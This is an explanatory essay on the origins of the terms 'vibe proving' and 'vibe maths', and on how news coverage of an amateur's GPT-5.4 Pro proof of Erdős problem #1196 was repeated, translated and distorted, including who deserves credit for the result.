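People were already applying the idea to mathematics that summer, usually under the name "vibe proving". In an early example, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* in August 2025 that she, like many colleagues, had been tempted to try "vibe proving", which she described as "having a math chat with an LLM as one would with a colleague". In her experience, the answers tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the frontier of research. Every model she asked had made the same mistake about a technical point in her field. She wrote that she would never trust a language model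 to provide a proof she couldn't verify herself.

In September, West (2025) raised almost the opposite possibility in *Vibe Proving*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum. GPT-5 had completed a formal proof for West by making small changes in response to Lean's error messages until none were left. West asked whether it mattered how someone reached a proof if they understood the theorem and Lean accepted every step.

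The phrase then appeared in research papers. Brecht Verbeken and four colleagues used it in the title of a paper dated 21 February 2026, "Early Evidence of Vibe-Proving with Consumer LLMs", which SciTechDaily's *For the First Time ChatGPT Has Solved an Unproven Math Problem* cites. A press release from Verbeken's university, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, titled *ChatGPT can autonomously provide mathematical proofs*, describes vibe-proving as using language models "to explore and structure high-level theoretical reasoning". His group wanted to know whether vibe-proving would develop as fast as vibe coding, which had gone from a helpful tool to a nearly autonomous code generator. Andres Algaba, one of his co-authors, expected human verification to become the bottleneck.

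By spring the term "vibe proving" had reached a general audience. On 27 March the radio programme Science Friday introduced *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete* (2026), a conversation with Riehl and the mathematician Daniel Litt, with the line "Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math". On 10 April, three days before Price entered his prompt, Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, used the term in a workshop talk. His slides, *Lean* (2026), gave the heading "Vibe Proving" to a result by Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon, who had solved an Erdős problem with a $1,000 prize and used ChatGPT to write the proof in Lean. Alexeev was later the first author of the paper on #1196.

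Most of these writers emphasised checking. Riehl insisted on it, West relied on Lean for it and Algaba worried about how long it would take. De Moura was the most blunt, stating on a slide that without the verifier, "an AI said so" is not mathematics.

### Who came up with "vibe mathing"?

Howlett used the phrase once in the body of the article, in brackets in the tenth paragraph. He wrote that an AI researcher had given Price and Barreto their ChatGPT Pro subscriptions "to encourage their 'vibe mathing'". There the phrase refers to the pair's hobby in late 2025, not to what Price did on 13 April. The old headline connected the two by using the phrase as a verb for solving the problem.

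Howlett put the phrase in quotation marks but attributed it to no one. He may have been quoting Price, Barreto or the researcher who paid for the subscriptions, or he may have been signalling that he had made it up himself. Varsity's profile of Barreto, published before #1196, described the same activity more plainly, as "experimenting with using AI to solve these problems".

There is no known example of "vibe mathing" from before 24 April 2026. The nearest earlier wording is the title of Mindplex's *AI-generated fun with vibe coding, math and physics* (October 2025). Its author used the model Grok 4 to write code and to explore the mathematics and physics behind a project. In the title, "vibe" more naturally applies only to "coding", though it could also be read as applying to "math".

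This is weak evidence that the magazine invented the phrase. Price and Barreto met on Discord, where conversations mostly don't show up in web searches, and anyone who knew "vibe coding" could easily have thought of "vibe mathing". Several people probably did. There is much better evidence that Scientific American made the phrase famous. Two days after the article appeared, Trend Reader's *An Amateur Just Cracked a 60-Year-Old Erdős Problem With ChatGPT* (2026) described "vibe math" as "the term making the rounds". By the same weekend, a user had referred to a "vibe-mathematics proof" in the Hacker News thread, which began with a link to the article.

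Whoever coined "vibe maths", the idea was older. The term *vibe proving* had already been in use for at least eight months, so the phrase in the headline was a variation on an established expression.

### How the label became a technique

Later pages attributed the phrase to Price himself, and one explained it as his method. The Slop News wrote that Price and Barreto "called it 'vibe mathing'", which is possible but goes beyond what Howlett reported. *Amateur uses ChatGPT to solve 60-year-old unsolved math problem*, a machine-written summary on the aggregator feedbagel that lists pr337h4m as its author, claimed that Price had "employed what he calls 'vibe-maths'" and explained this as using the AI to explore unconventional approaches. That explanation seems to combine the old headline with the line below it about "a method no human had thought of", which described the model's proof rather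 than Price's strategy.

On 28 April, ChatAI's *A 23-Year-Old Amateur Used ChatGPT* (2026), which carries a notice that it was generated with AI assistance, supplied a definition and attributed it to Price, claiming that he described his approach as "intuitive questioning combined with repeated trials". Price said nothing like this in the interview with Howlett. He said that he was giving Erdős problems to the AI "and seeing what it can come up with". The definition also doesn't fit the solution of #1196, which took one prompt. It is closer to how he and Barreto had worked in December, with batches of problems and repeated checks.

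The words may have come from a translation. ChatAI lists three other websites and the forum thread as its sources, but not Scientific American, and its version of Tao's closing remarks differs from the magazine's. Where Howlett quoted him on large numbers "and their anatomy", ChatAI has "and their structures", and "a nice achievement" has become "a beautiful result". One would expect such changes if the quotation had been translated into another language and back. A writer in that language would also have needed to explain "vibe maths" to readers, and the explanation could then have been translated into English as Price's own words. This is only a guess, but it would explain why no English-speaking interviewer seems to have heard the definition. Translation also turned "vibe maths" into "vibe matching".

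Trend Reader had published the most elaborate version two days earlier. It described an unnamed hobbyist who had spent months bouncing ideas off a chatbot. Supposedly "by the author's own description", he talked through the problem in plain English, went back and forth over possible approaches while checking each step by hand, and finally translated the key idea into formal language for experts to review. The page concluded that "the AI did not produce the proof".

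Almost all of this contradicts the record. On 13 April, Price sent one prompt and received a complete proof, and by his own account he can't check such proofs himself. Trend Reader doesn't mention his name, the problem's number or the model he used, which suggests that the page is based on little more than the headline. Someone who knew that vibe coding involves a long conversation with a chatbot could have read that an amateur had "vibe-mathsed" a problem and inferred this story by analogy, since that is what the phrase would normally mean.

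### How well the label fits

"Vibe maths" describes the event well in one respect. Apart from the problem statement, the prompt contains no mathematics beyond the words "number theory and primitive sets". It doesn't suggest a method, cite a theorem or warn against approaches that had failed. Price asked for a proof and reminded the model to be creative, which he could have done with a problem in any field.

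*Vibe Reasoning* (2025), a paper from four months earlier, formally defines vibe reasoning as a process in which the AI does the substantive work of exploring, proving and verifying. The human guides it by intuition, giving generic advice such as "try small cases" or "this approach isn't promising", and senses when to change course and when to declare success. Price's prompt was similarly generic, but the model's first answer was the proof, so he gave no further guidance and did less than a vibe reasoner would by this definition.

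The comparison with programming fails when it comes to checking the result. A person who can't read code can still run it and see whether the program works, and for many purposes "mostly works" is good enough. A proof can't be tested this way. If one step fails, the theorem is unproved, however convincing the rest looks, and a reader without training has no way to notice. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* assumes that the human steers by evaluating outputs, which Price could not do on his own. The word "vibe-maths" leaves out what turned his answer into a result. Barreto recognised its importance, experts worked through a draft that Lichtman found poorly written, and Lean later confirmed the argument.

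Lean can do much of the checking, but it doesn't remove the need for expertise. One Hacker News reader gave the problem to ChatGPT Pro, got an answer in 20 minutes and posted it, wishing he "was math smart to know if it worked or not". Another reader told him to have the model formalise it in Lean. Others objected that he would then have to judge whether the Lean statement expressed the original problem, which also takes mathematical knowledge. A defender replied, rightly, that checking a definition is usually far easier than checking a long proof, but this reader still couldn't do it alone. Price had been in much the same position on 13 April, except that he could send his answer to Barreto.

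## How the story changed as it was repeated

Most later versions of the story derive from Howlett's article in Scientific American, and small details often show which source an outlet used. An outlet that described the conjecture as a question about the lowest score probably relied on the article as it stood before it was corrected on 28 April, or on a copy of that version. The BBC conducted its own interviews with Price and Lichtman in May, and a separate group of Spanish and French versions derives from its account.

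### Hacker News and the first retellings

The Hacker News thread that pr337h4m opened on Saturday 25 April had 436 points after 18 hours and 447 in a later copy. Points are users' votes, so they don't measure how many people read the story. No audience figures are available for the other outlets that carried it.

The story became more accurate in the thread because a reader posted the prompt and the thinking time from the chat log. Others reran the prompt. One reported that the newer GPT-5.5 Pro had returned a proof of the same bound in 17 minutes, while another got no useful result from the free version of ChatGPT.

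Frank Landymore's retelling for the technology site Futurism, *Mathematicians Claim Significant Discovery Using ChatGPT*, lost little of the article. It kept Lichtman's complaint about the raw output and Tao's remark that the jury was still out, but left out the Erdős sum. Landymore added a cautionary example from the previous October, when the OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil had promoted a supposed AI solution to an Erdős problem. The model had drawn on an existing solution, and Weil deleted his post after competitors attacked it.

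Around the start of May, Bhattacharya called this a case of "the outsider beating the insiders" in *AI is revolutionising mathematics*, published in the British magazine The Spectator. He wrote that Price had solved the problem "last week", which fits the date of the earlier magazine article better than the date of the proof.

Other retellings were much shorter. Random Chaos' *ChatGPT Pro cracks 60-year-old Erdős problem with novel approach* is a summary that credits Hacker News as its source. Verma's (2026) *23-year-old with no mathematics training solves 60-year-old math problem*, published on 27 April for the Indian news app Inshorts, tells the story in three sentences. One says that Price and an undergraduate "verified the result together", which leaves out the experts who checked it. The item links to 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, so an American interview seems to have reached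 Inshorts readers through a Chinese-language version.

### Into other languages

The Japanese site Gigazine also ran the story on 27 April. The next day, Yoonseo Lee reported it for the South Korean site Digital Today, drawing on Gigazine's report. That same day, a Taiwanese technology site published King of Computer Media's *A 23-year-old amateur mathematician relied on ChatGPT* (2026), which cites the American magazine.

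These two articles describe the same working method for Price, and both then mention researchers who use ChatGPT to find forgotten partial solutions in old papers. Howlett wrote none of this, so the articles probably had another common source, perhaps Gigazine's.

The Taiwanese article also reads like a machine translation. Its English text comes from the site's own Chinese version, and Erdős appears as "Addiscus", "Edich" and "Adish", and Tao as "Tao Zhexuan", from his Chinese name.

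Two Chinese accounts reached English readers through BestHub, a site that condenses and republishes articles. One is by Data Party THU, the platform of a research centre at Tsinghua University. That account is more technical than most newspaper versions and mentions the von Mangoldt function and the earlier bound of 1.399. The other is by a publisher called Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing.

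In Germany, heise online published one of the most careful accounts anywhere. It explained the conjecture correctly, mentioned the check in Lean and drew on Tao's comments in the forum as well as the magazine. The account on Mein-MMO, a German gaming site, was much worse. *An amateur has just solved a 60-year-old mathematical problem by consulting ChatGPT* gets Price's age and the experts' remarks roughly right, but it describes a different problem, about the divisibility of binomial coefficients, which Howlett's article doesn't mention.

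Hi-News.ru published the Russian version, *Как ChatGPT решил задачу, над которой математики бились 60 лет* ("How ChatGPT solved a problem that mathematicians struggled with for 60 years", 2026), on 1 May. It gives the problem's number and the 80 minutes, and correctly calls Price British. Build Fast with AI, a company that sells AI training, published a long English article the same day, *GPT-5.4 Solved a 60-Year Math Problem* (2026). Its references include the magazine, The Decoder, heise online and the forum.

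### The BBC programme and its descendants

On 16 May the BBC devoted an episode of More or Less, its programme about numbers in the news, to the proof. More or Less' *Erdos Problem 1196* (2026) lasts nine minutes. The programme's web page, BBC World Service's *Erdos Problem 1196* (2026), lists four broadcasts that weekend for different parts of the world.

The presenter, Charlotte McDonald, interviewed both Price and Lichtman. Lichtman recalled that he was "immediately very skeptical" when he got the message about the solution. After about an hour with the raw output, he found it "pretty clear" that the proof was correct. McDonald defined a primitive set and then told listeners that everything else was "way too complicated". Leaving out the rest meant that listeners didn't learn what the model had proved, but it also kept the programme from making the mistakes that other outlets made.

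There were a few errors in More or Less too. McDonald gave the model's time as "under 80 minutes", when it was 80 minutes and 17 seconds, and introduced the episode by mentioning "50 year old maths puzzles". The programme's podcast page also has "fifty-year-old conundrum", while the World Service page correctly gives 60 years. The surviving machine transcript describes Price as a Brit "with after math degree". This may be a mishearing of "half a maths degree", which would fit Quanta Magazine's report that he left college before finishing.

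Nearly four months later, the BBC's Spanish service turned the programme into an article. The Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre carried BBC News Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* (2026) on 6 September, and the Argentine site MDZ ran it the next day. The article's opening follows McDonald's script closely, from the centuries of struggle with hard problems to the events of 13 April. McDonald had said that AI "appeared to solve" the problem, but BBC Mundo wrote that AI had solved it. The stronger wording was justified because Lean had confirmed the proof.

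The story then reached Chile on 8 September, in BioBioChile's *La IA resolvió en 80 minutos un antiguo problema matemático* (2026), and France on 30 September, in Linternaute's *Mathématiques : l'homme qui travaillait depuis 7 ans à déchiffrer une énigme* (2026).

The French article names only "la BBC" as its source, but its headline is almost a translation of the Spanish one. Both refer to deciphering an enigma, an expression that doesn't occur in the English programme. Linternaute therefore probably worked from the Spanish article, so its quotations from Price and Lichtman would have been translated twice. The French article also doesn't mention that the events took place in April, so a reader could easily take them for recent news.

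### The claims compared

In this table, "incomplete" marks a claim that has some basis in the record but leaves out something that changes its meaning.

| Wording | Outlet and date | What the record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a boring Monday afternoon" | King of Computer Media, 28 April | Howlett wrote "idle", and Price described a habit | Incomplete |
| "in one prompt" | More or Less, 16 May | One prompt produced the proof; Price used the model again for the write-up and a check | True |
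| "No Expert Could Solve" | ChatAI, 28 April | No expert had solved it, but Tao thinks it was easier than expected | Incomplete |
| "7 años trabajando" (seven years working on it) | BBC News Mundo, 6 September | For four of the seven years Lichtman was also working on #164, which he solved first | Incomplete |
| "the lowest value of this sum would be exactly 1" | King of Computer Media, 28 April | The highest possible score falls towards 1 | False |
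| "In late 2025" | Data Party THU, undated | Price ran the prompt on 13 April 2026 | False |
| "from the US" | Physics World, 29 May | Price lives in southwest England | False |
| "A student" | Lee, 28 April | Barreto was the student | False |
| "did not directly provide the correct answer" | Lee, 28 April | The model's first answer was the proof | False |
| "I don't even know what this problem is" | heise online, about 29 April | Price said "I didn't know what the problem was" | False |
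| "une question astucieuse" (a clever question) | Linternaute, 30 September | Price said "a clever prompt" | True |
| "This is a beautiful result" | Verma, 27 April | Tao said "a nice achievement" and added a caution | Incomplete |
| "divisibility of binomial coefficients" | Mein-MMO, undated | The problem is about primitive sets | False |
| "fifty-year-old conundrum" | More or Less, podcast page, 16 May | The problem was about 60 years old | False |

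### Was Price bored?

Howlett wrote that Price entered the problem "on an idle Monday afternoon". The word "idle", which alone sets the mood, is Howlett's own, since it stands outside the quotation marks in his text. It can describe either free time or a person with nothing to do, so a translator has to choose.

ChatAI kept the phrase "idle afternoon" but left out that it was a Monday. The Taiwanese version called it "a boring Monday afternoon", and a blog post of 6 May, *23-Year-Old Non-Math Major Solves 60-Year-Old Math Mystery with ChatGPT* (2026), called it "peaceful". Hi-News.ru wrote only that it happened "on one of the Mondays" ("в один из понедельников"). Random Chaos left out the afternoon and wrote that Price prompted the model "on a whim", while Landymore wrote that Price had "seemingly stumbled on" the solution.

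The Taiwanese wording comes closest to saying that Price did it out of boredom, but even there "boring" describes the afternoon. This English text was translated from Chinese, so "boring" may just be a clumsy translation of "idle".

Price gave a different reason. He told Howlett that he was "just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes", and on More or Less he described trying such problems while "not really expecting anything to come of it". The versions that portray him as casual are therefore fair, but boredom doesn't explain a hobby he had kept up since December.

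### One prompt, and a clever one

The detail about the single prompt changed less than almost anything else as the story was repeated. It appears in the Indian summary, the Russian article and the BBC programme, and it is true of the proof itself.

That account leaves out some of what Price did with the model. He also had it write up the proof as a paper, and he told the BBC that he had passed the solution to "another version of the model" to check for errors, and it found none. This matches the routine he and Barreto had followed for months. Physics World reported that he had fed in the problem statement "without other information", but the prompt also told the model not to search the internet and to be creative.

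Four months after the BBC interview, a French article reported that Price had thought up "une question astucieuse" (a clever question). This seems hard to reconcile with his telling Scientific American in April that he didn't know what the problem was. The French article may have credited him with an insight he never claimed.

In the English recording, Price says "I came up with a clever prompt", so the word "clever" is his own and the translation is faithful. This doesn't contradict his other remark, which is about the mathematics rather than the prompt. The chat log supports both remarks, since it shows that Price supplied no mathematical ideas but took care to present the task as a test of creativity.

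The French wording is still a little misleading. In an article about a famous mathematical question, "a clever question" can sound as though Price had posed the question himself or found a new approach to it, which "prompt" does not imply. Linternaute also left out the second model's check, so its readers don't learn that Price tried to test the answer.

In its summary, the site that hosts the programme's transcript credited the result to "clever prompt engineering", although nobody is known to have tested whether the wording helped by comparing it with a plainer prompt. The summary also gives the model as GPT-4 Pro, but it appears as GPT-5.4 Pro in the transcript below.

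### Seven years in a headline

The account of how long Lichtman had spent on #1196 lost its qualifiers when it was shortened to seven years. On More or Less, Lichtman said that he had solved #164, the Erdős primitive set conjecture, after four years. McDonald added that he had been thinking about #1196 "too for all that time" and had then worked on it for another three years. She later called #1196 the problem he "had been thinking about for seven years".

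The programme's web pages changed "thinking about" to "working on". BBC Mundo put the seven years of work in its headline without mentioning the other problem. BioBioChile then wrote in its headline that AI had solved in 80 minutes what an expert failed to solve in seven years. Each change is small, but the last version reads like a race in which the expert and the AI both worked on the same problem and nothing else.

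Linternaute's headline repeats the same seven years and calls them "recherche acharnée", or relentless research, but the article gives four years to #164 and three to #1196. It leaves out the English broadcast's words "for all that time", and without them the two periods no longer overlap. The broadcast therefore supports the headline better than the article does.

If McDonald's account is right, Lichtman had #1196 in mind for at least seven years. His four years on #164 were also useful for #1196, since the 2022 proof contained the best earlier bound for it. But his own forum comments suggest a long-standing interest that he returned to from time to time. The seven-year total is also approximate, since he proved #164 in 2022 and another three years only reach 2025.

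The seven-year figure appeared before the broadcast. On 1 May Build Fast with AI wrote that Lichtman had spent seven years "on problems in this family", which is more accurate than any of the headlines. Later in the same article, this became seven years "of dedicated work" towards the result that Price obtained in an afternoon. Data Party THU also links the seven years to the bound of 1.399, although that bound was already in print in 2022. Neither gives a source for the figure, which may come from something Lichtman wrote in April.

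### "No expert could solve"

ChatAI's headline calls #1196 a "Math Problem No Expert Could Solve". Howlett had written that world-class mathematicians "tried and failed" to solve it. The headline's "could" implies that they were incapable of solving it, and the evidence for that is poor. Tao thought the problem was perhaps easier than expected and that people had suffered from "some kind of mental block". Lichtman needed only about an hour to see that the proof worked.

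It's also unclear how many experts had tried to solve the problem. Only Lichtman's efforts on it are known in any detail, though Tao referred to others who had looked at it. McDonald's statement that mathematicians "have been working on it for decades" is true if it means that the question was open and some of them returned to it, but less convincing if it means that they worked on it continuously.

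Hi-News.ru exaggerated more than anyone else. One of its section headings is "Самая сложная задача в математике" ("The hardest problem in mathematics"). A picture caption makes the weaker claim that it is one of Erdős's hardest problems. The article gives no evidence for either claim, and it later reports Tao's explanation that everyone had taken a wrong turn at the first step, which suggests the problem was easier than that.

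### A correction that came too late

Tech & Business had already published the faulty description of the Erdős sum when the magazine corrected it on 28 April. The Taiwanese article, published the same day as the correction, said Erdős had guessed "the lowest value of this sum would be exactly 1". That sentence was still there after King of Computer Media last updated the page on 5 August. Random Chaos made a similar mistake by calling #1196 a question about the "lower bound" of the sum.

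This error is easy to trace because it appears in the original article and the copies but not in the corrected version. None of the copies mentions the editor's note. Anyone who had rewritten the article before it was corrected would have had to go back to it to see the change.

The Russian article appears to draw on a later source. It uses Lichtman's full name, Jared Duker Lichtman, which the editor's note had clarified, and it correctly reports that he proved in 2022 that the primes have the highest score, about 1.64. But it says that the score of a set of very large numbers will tend to exactly 1, which is true only of the maximum score. This repeats an earlier omission of the word "maximum", which the magazine had already corrected.

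### Quotations that came back changed

Price told Howlett, "I didn't know what the problem was." The German article translated this, and heise online's English version translated it back as "I don't even know what this problem is." The present tense makes it sound as if Price still didn't know what he had solved when he gave the interview, when he meant that he hadn't known the problem when he typed it in.

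About two days later, Build Fast with AI printed the same words and attributed them to the American magazine, where they have never appeared. Its references include heise online, which makes it fairly certain that the quotation came from there. It also used the quotation to argue that the solution came from "an amateur who didn't fully understand what he was solving". Price probably didn't fully understand the proof, since he says he can't check such proofs, but the quotation isn't evidence of that.

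The Taiwanese version also uses the present tense, in "I don't know what the problem is". The change may have arisen independently, because Chinese verbs don't mark tense and anyone translating back into English has to guess it. Hi-News.ru kept the past tense, with a Russian sentence meaning "I had no idea what the problem was".

Tao's praise changed in a similar way. In Verma's summary, "a nice achievement" became "This is a beautiful result," and the caution that followed it is missing. ChatAI used the phrase "a beautiful result" a day later. The most likely common source is a Chinese article, since Verma's summary links to 36Kr. That would also explain why ChatAI's definition of "vibe maths" sounds like a translation.

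Some retranslations were harmless. Lichtman's "raw output" became "raw data" in Mein-MMO and "données brutes" in Linternaute, which is odd because a proof isn't data, but both articles still conveyed his judgement. Linternaute also strengthened his description of the idea from "very nice" to "excellente".

### Details that nobody reported

Some claims have no known source. The clearest example is the working method that the Taiwanese and Korean articles attributed to Price. According to the Taiwanese article, he "allowed AI to freely think" and then left the choice to humans. In the Korean article, Lee wrote that Price let ChatGPT generate ideas, selected and refined the results, and connected "viable clues" into a solution. Lee added that ChatGPT wasn't a tool that "produces a finished answer" in this collaboration, and concluded that human judgement matters more than skill in using AI.

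The chat log contradicts all of this. The model's first answer was a complete but badly written proof, and there were no clues to choose from. Howlett had described a single prompt and a raw proof that an expert had to sift through. A writer may have taken the sifting that Lichtman described and attributed it to Price. The moral about human judgement may still be reasonable, but it applies to Barreto, Lichtman and Tao.

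A similar mix-up probably led to Price being called a student. The only student in the magazine's article is Barreto, whom Lee doesn't mention. Castelvecchi later reported that Price had not yet attended university.

The blog post of 6 May went further and gave a made-up wording for the prompt, although its list of sources includes the Hacker News thread that contains the real prompt.

The late 2025 date was a more innocent mistake. Howlett wrote that Price and Barreto began working on Erdős problems "late last year". Data Party THU applied that date to #1196 itself and also dated the magazine's interview to 2025. The proof can't date from then, because the two were still using the older GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. In the other summary on BestHub, from Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, Price and Barreto together enter a "randomly selected" problem, although Barreto's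 role was to receive the answer. This version also attributes details of their earlier hobby to the proof.

The mistake about Price's country is harder to explain. On 29 May, Physics World called him "an amateur mathematician from the US". Scientific American doesn't say where he lives, so a writer who relied on the magazine would have had to look elsewhere or guess. The right answer was easy to find by then. The BBC had introduced him as a Brit on 16 May, and Castelvecchi's feature in Nature had placed him in southwest England eight days before the Physics World article.

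## What people contributed and how reports credited it

Some reports credit Price with solving the problem, some credit ChatGPT and others credit a team. The people involved have described their parts in interviews, on Bloom's forum and in the paper they wrote together, so most of the work can be traced to a particular contributor. People did nearly all of their mathematical work on the problem after the model had given its answer.

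### From the prompt to the paper

Price chose the problem, wrote the prompt and posted the answer. He could do this without understanding the question because Bloom had already put it into a usable form. Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and, according to Quanta Magazine, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each one for his site.

Price also had a second copy of the model look for errors. It found none, but that was weak evidence. Castelvecchi wrote that language models can be useful checkers but still miss many errors and report some that don't exist.

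Barreto recognised that the result mattered and found people to read it. Finding readers was difficult because by 2026 people were posting far more AI-written proofs than mathematicians could read. Bloom complained to Quanta about papers of 100 to 200 pages from people who had let an AI write the proof and check it too. "No human has read it," he said, "and no human is going to read it." Barreto sent the solution to Lichtman, who knew more about the problem than almost anyone. Tao and other mathematicians followed the forum, so one of them might have noticed Price's post anyway.

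Lichtman said on More or Less that he read the raw output for about an hour before he was satisfied it was correct. He and Tao then shortened the argument so that, as Scientific American put it, the proof "better distills the LLM's key insight".

The next step was to check the proof in Lean. Math Inc., a start-up in California, makes a program called Gauss that translates ordinary proofs into Lean. Alexeev and colleagues credit the company with the Lean version of #1196, while Castelvecchi wrote that Barreto produced it with the company's software. Both may be right if Barreto ran the program and the company published the result. Castelvecchi called #1196 a rare case in which a program could do the translation automatically. So far, people can write only a limited range of mathematics in Lean, so it presumably helped that this proof relies on standard facts about prime numbers.

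The eight authors released their paper on 4 May, three weeks after Price's prompt. Tao described it as a work in progress and said they had put out an early version because of "the public interest in this problem". The press coverage probably led them to release it sooner.

### Poor writing and a sound argument

Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out "what it was trying to say". This is a complaint about the writing, but several writers took "quite poor" to mean that people had to fix the proof. A proof needs fixing if one of its steps doesn't follow from the earlier ones. In a badly written proof, every step may be correct, but the reader struggles to see why the steps are there or which of them matter.

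Tao wrote on the Bloom forum that AI-generated proofs, including this one, tend to "dwell at length" on routine parts of an argument without stressing the most original ones. Readers had to pick out this proof's original part, the use of the von Mangoldt function to build a random chain, from a good deal of standard material.

Correct proofs by people can cause the same trouble. Quanta described an exchange from November 2025 about another Erdős problem, #1102. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and does mathematics in his spare time, had posted progress made without AI. Tao replied that he had found a flaw. After a quick back-and-forth, van Doorn convinced him that there was none, and Tao wrote, "I see how your argument works now. Nice!" Van Doorn had to explain his proof but not change it. Price couldn't have answered questions about his proof, so Lichtman had to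 rely on the text.

Lichtman accepted the raw output after an hour, which is the best evidence that it was right as delivered, because an hour would be very little time to rebuild a proof he had failed to find for years. Bloom's page for the problem also states that GPT-5.4 Pro "proved" the bound, and Alexeev and colleagues attribute the initial proof to an "autonomous run" of the model.

The Lean check is less direct evidence on this point, because Math Inc. formalised what the paper calls "a version of our proof", meaning the authors' proof rather than the chatbot's text. The formalisation shows that the theorem is true and that the method works, but it would not reveal a gap in the raw output that somebody later closed. Nobody involved has reported such a gap.

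The authors write that the paper's final proofs "have been generated and reviewed by the human authors", with AI-generated proofs as starting points where appropriate. This describes how they wrote the paper, but it is easy to misread as saying that the model's proof of #1196 had failed.

Some reports nevertheless suggested that people had rescued the proof. Under the heading "The Nuance the Headlines Missed", ChatAI wrote that the story of an AI alone defeating the experts "does not hold up to scrutiny", and cited Lichtman's remark about the raw output. The result did need experts before anyone could rely on it, but the remark doesn't show that they supplied any missing mathematics. Trend Reader went further and denied that the AI had produced the proof at all.

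The Slop News reported correctly that Lichtman and Tao had distilled the output into something more elegant, but wrongly claimed that Lichtman had called this polished version a "Book Proof". Physics World quoted the original post, in which Lichtman gave that verdict "after reading the GPT5.4 proof". He was therefore praising the model's proof, even though he found it badly written.

Other reports left out the experts. BioBioChile's headline, that the AI solved the problem in 80 minutes, could suggest that the matter was settled when the model stopped. Linternaute mentioned Lichtman's hour of reading but omitted Barreto, Tao, the Lean check and the paper. Hi-News.ru mentioned only Tao in its opening paragraph, saying he had confirmed the result. Tao did work on the proof, but Lichtman is the one who has described checking the raw output.

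These omissions matter more than they would in a story about a mathematician's proof. A reader could conclude that a chatbot's proof is ready to use as soon as it appears, and Bloom complains that people treat such proofs this way.

### Generating, verifying and digesting a proof

When he announced the paper by Alexeev and colleagues, Tao divided mathematical problem solving into proof generation, proof verification and proof digestion. Generation means finding a proof, and verification means checking that it is correct. Digestion means turning a correct proof into an explanation that people can understand, connect with earlier work and build on. These steps tend to overlap when someone finds a proof by hand, because they usually come to understand much of it along the way. But Price had a proof of #1196 that he could neither verify nor explain, so generation was separate from the other two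 steps.

The model generated the proof in 80 minutes. Lichtman's first check took about an hour, and by the end of April heise online reported that the proof had passed in Lean. Tao called both the generation and the checking "extremely rapid due to modern AI tools", although that describes the Lean translation better than Lichtman's reading. Digesting the proof was slower and was still going on when the paper came out three weeks later. Tao wrote that this stage "requires expert human attention".

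In the forum thread, Lichtman pointed out that Erdős's 1935 argument could also be read as a chain of divisors, which showed how the new proof was related to the old ones. Tao conjectured that exactly balanced weights exist, and George Lowther, another contributor, proved it. These contributions weren't needed to solve #1196, but they helped turn one proof into a general method.

AI tools helped with digestion, as they had with the first two stages, but here people decided what to keep. Tao asked Google's Gemini to compare the proofs from Arb Research's repeat runs with earlier work on random factorisations. The authors also used ChatGPT to search the literature, proofread the paper and write code for several of its figures. Five of the paper's remarks came from ChatGPT's suggestions, including one that extends the flow argument to other kinds of chain, and the authors discarded several other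 suggestions.

How much it matters that people digest a proof depends on what one thinks mathematics is for. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Castelvecchi that its goal is "to understand mathematical phenomena", and that people therefore need to be involved. By that standard, a correct proof is unfinished until someone understands it. Bloom's site has the narrower purpose of recording whether anyone has answered a question, and a correct proof is enough for that.

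### Which results came from AI?

The method also led to proofs of several other theorems, and the authors disclosed how they had used AI for most of them. Tao described the work as ranging from "completely autonomous AI queries" to "traditional pen-and-paper calculations".

| Result | Where the initial proof came from | Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| #1196 | An autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro | Math Inc., with Gauss |
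| #1217, on long chains of divisors | A similar autonomous run | None listed |
| #164, the new short proof | People, with help from GPT-5.4 Pro | Alexeev, with OpenAI's Codex |
| Odd Banks–Martin conjecture | People, with help from an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro | None listed |
| The prime 2 is Erdős-strong | People, with help from GPT-5.4 Pro | Alexeev, with Codex |
| The 2004 inequality of Ahlswede, Khachatrian and Sárközy | No AI contribution listed | None listed |

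Words such as "help" can cover anything from a small calculation to most of a proof. The authors are more precise about #164. They write that the main human contributions there were the downward chain and two lemmas, which they used to show that the flow into each number never exceeds the flow out. Tao gave an example of such mixed work, in which people suggested key inequalities that AI tools could then quickly test numerically or even prove. The disclosure doesn't link any human contribution to a particular author, so readers can't tell from it what Li, Shah or Tang did, for example.

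The most surprising entry is #1217, a problem as old as #1196 that an autonomous run also proved. Castelvecchi, Quanta and the BBC don't mention it. The second success would be less remarkable if the run could draw on the proof of #1196, but the authors don't say whether it could. The lack of coverage also suggests that much of the interest in #1196 was due to Price, since #1217 had no comparable story about an amateur.

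The final proof of #1217 also differs substantially from the output it started with. The solution on the forum used random clocks attached to the primes. A commenter, apparently Tao, adapted it to a related random process that was easier to analyse, and the paper then proved the theorem with the exactly balanced weights instead. The model deserves credit for answering the question, but people reorganised the proof that appears in the paper.

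Tao counted two of the six main theorems as formalised in Lean when he announced the paper. The paper describes Lean versions of three, as in the table. The other three rely on human review.

### Price, ChatGPT or a team?

heise online began its article by saying that Price "has solved a decades-old mathematical problem with a single prompt". The BBC News Mundo headline also has an amateur solving it ("resuelto por un aficionado"). There is a reasonable case for this. Price decided to try the problem, got an answer and published it under his own name, with a warning that it was only a "supposed" solution. People ordinarily get the credit for what they do with their tools, and nobody else had posted a proof.

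But a tool usually carries out its user's idea, and Price didn't have an idea for the proof. Van Doorn, who does much more of the mathematics than Price did, told Quanta that he tries to understand, simplify and generalise what a language model gives him. He still thinks that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI" because the ideas weren't his.

The case for "ChatGPT solved it" is therefore stronger. The model supplied the mathematical argument, and Arb Research later obtained proofs from the model without Price. Bloom, Tao and the paper all attribute the first proof to the model. But this wording can suggest that the model also picked the problem, knew that the proof was right and told the world, when people did all three. The Decoder, for example, credited the model with the solution and the write-up but never mentioned Price.

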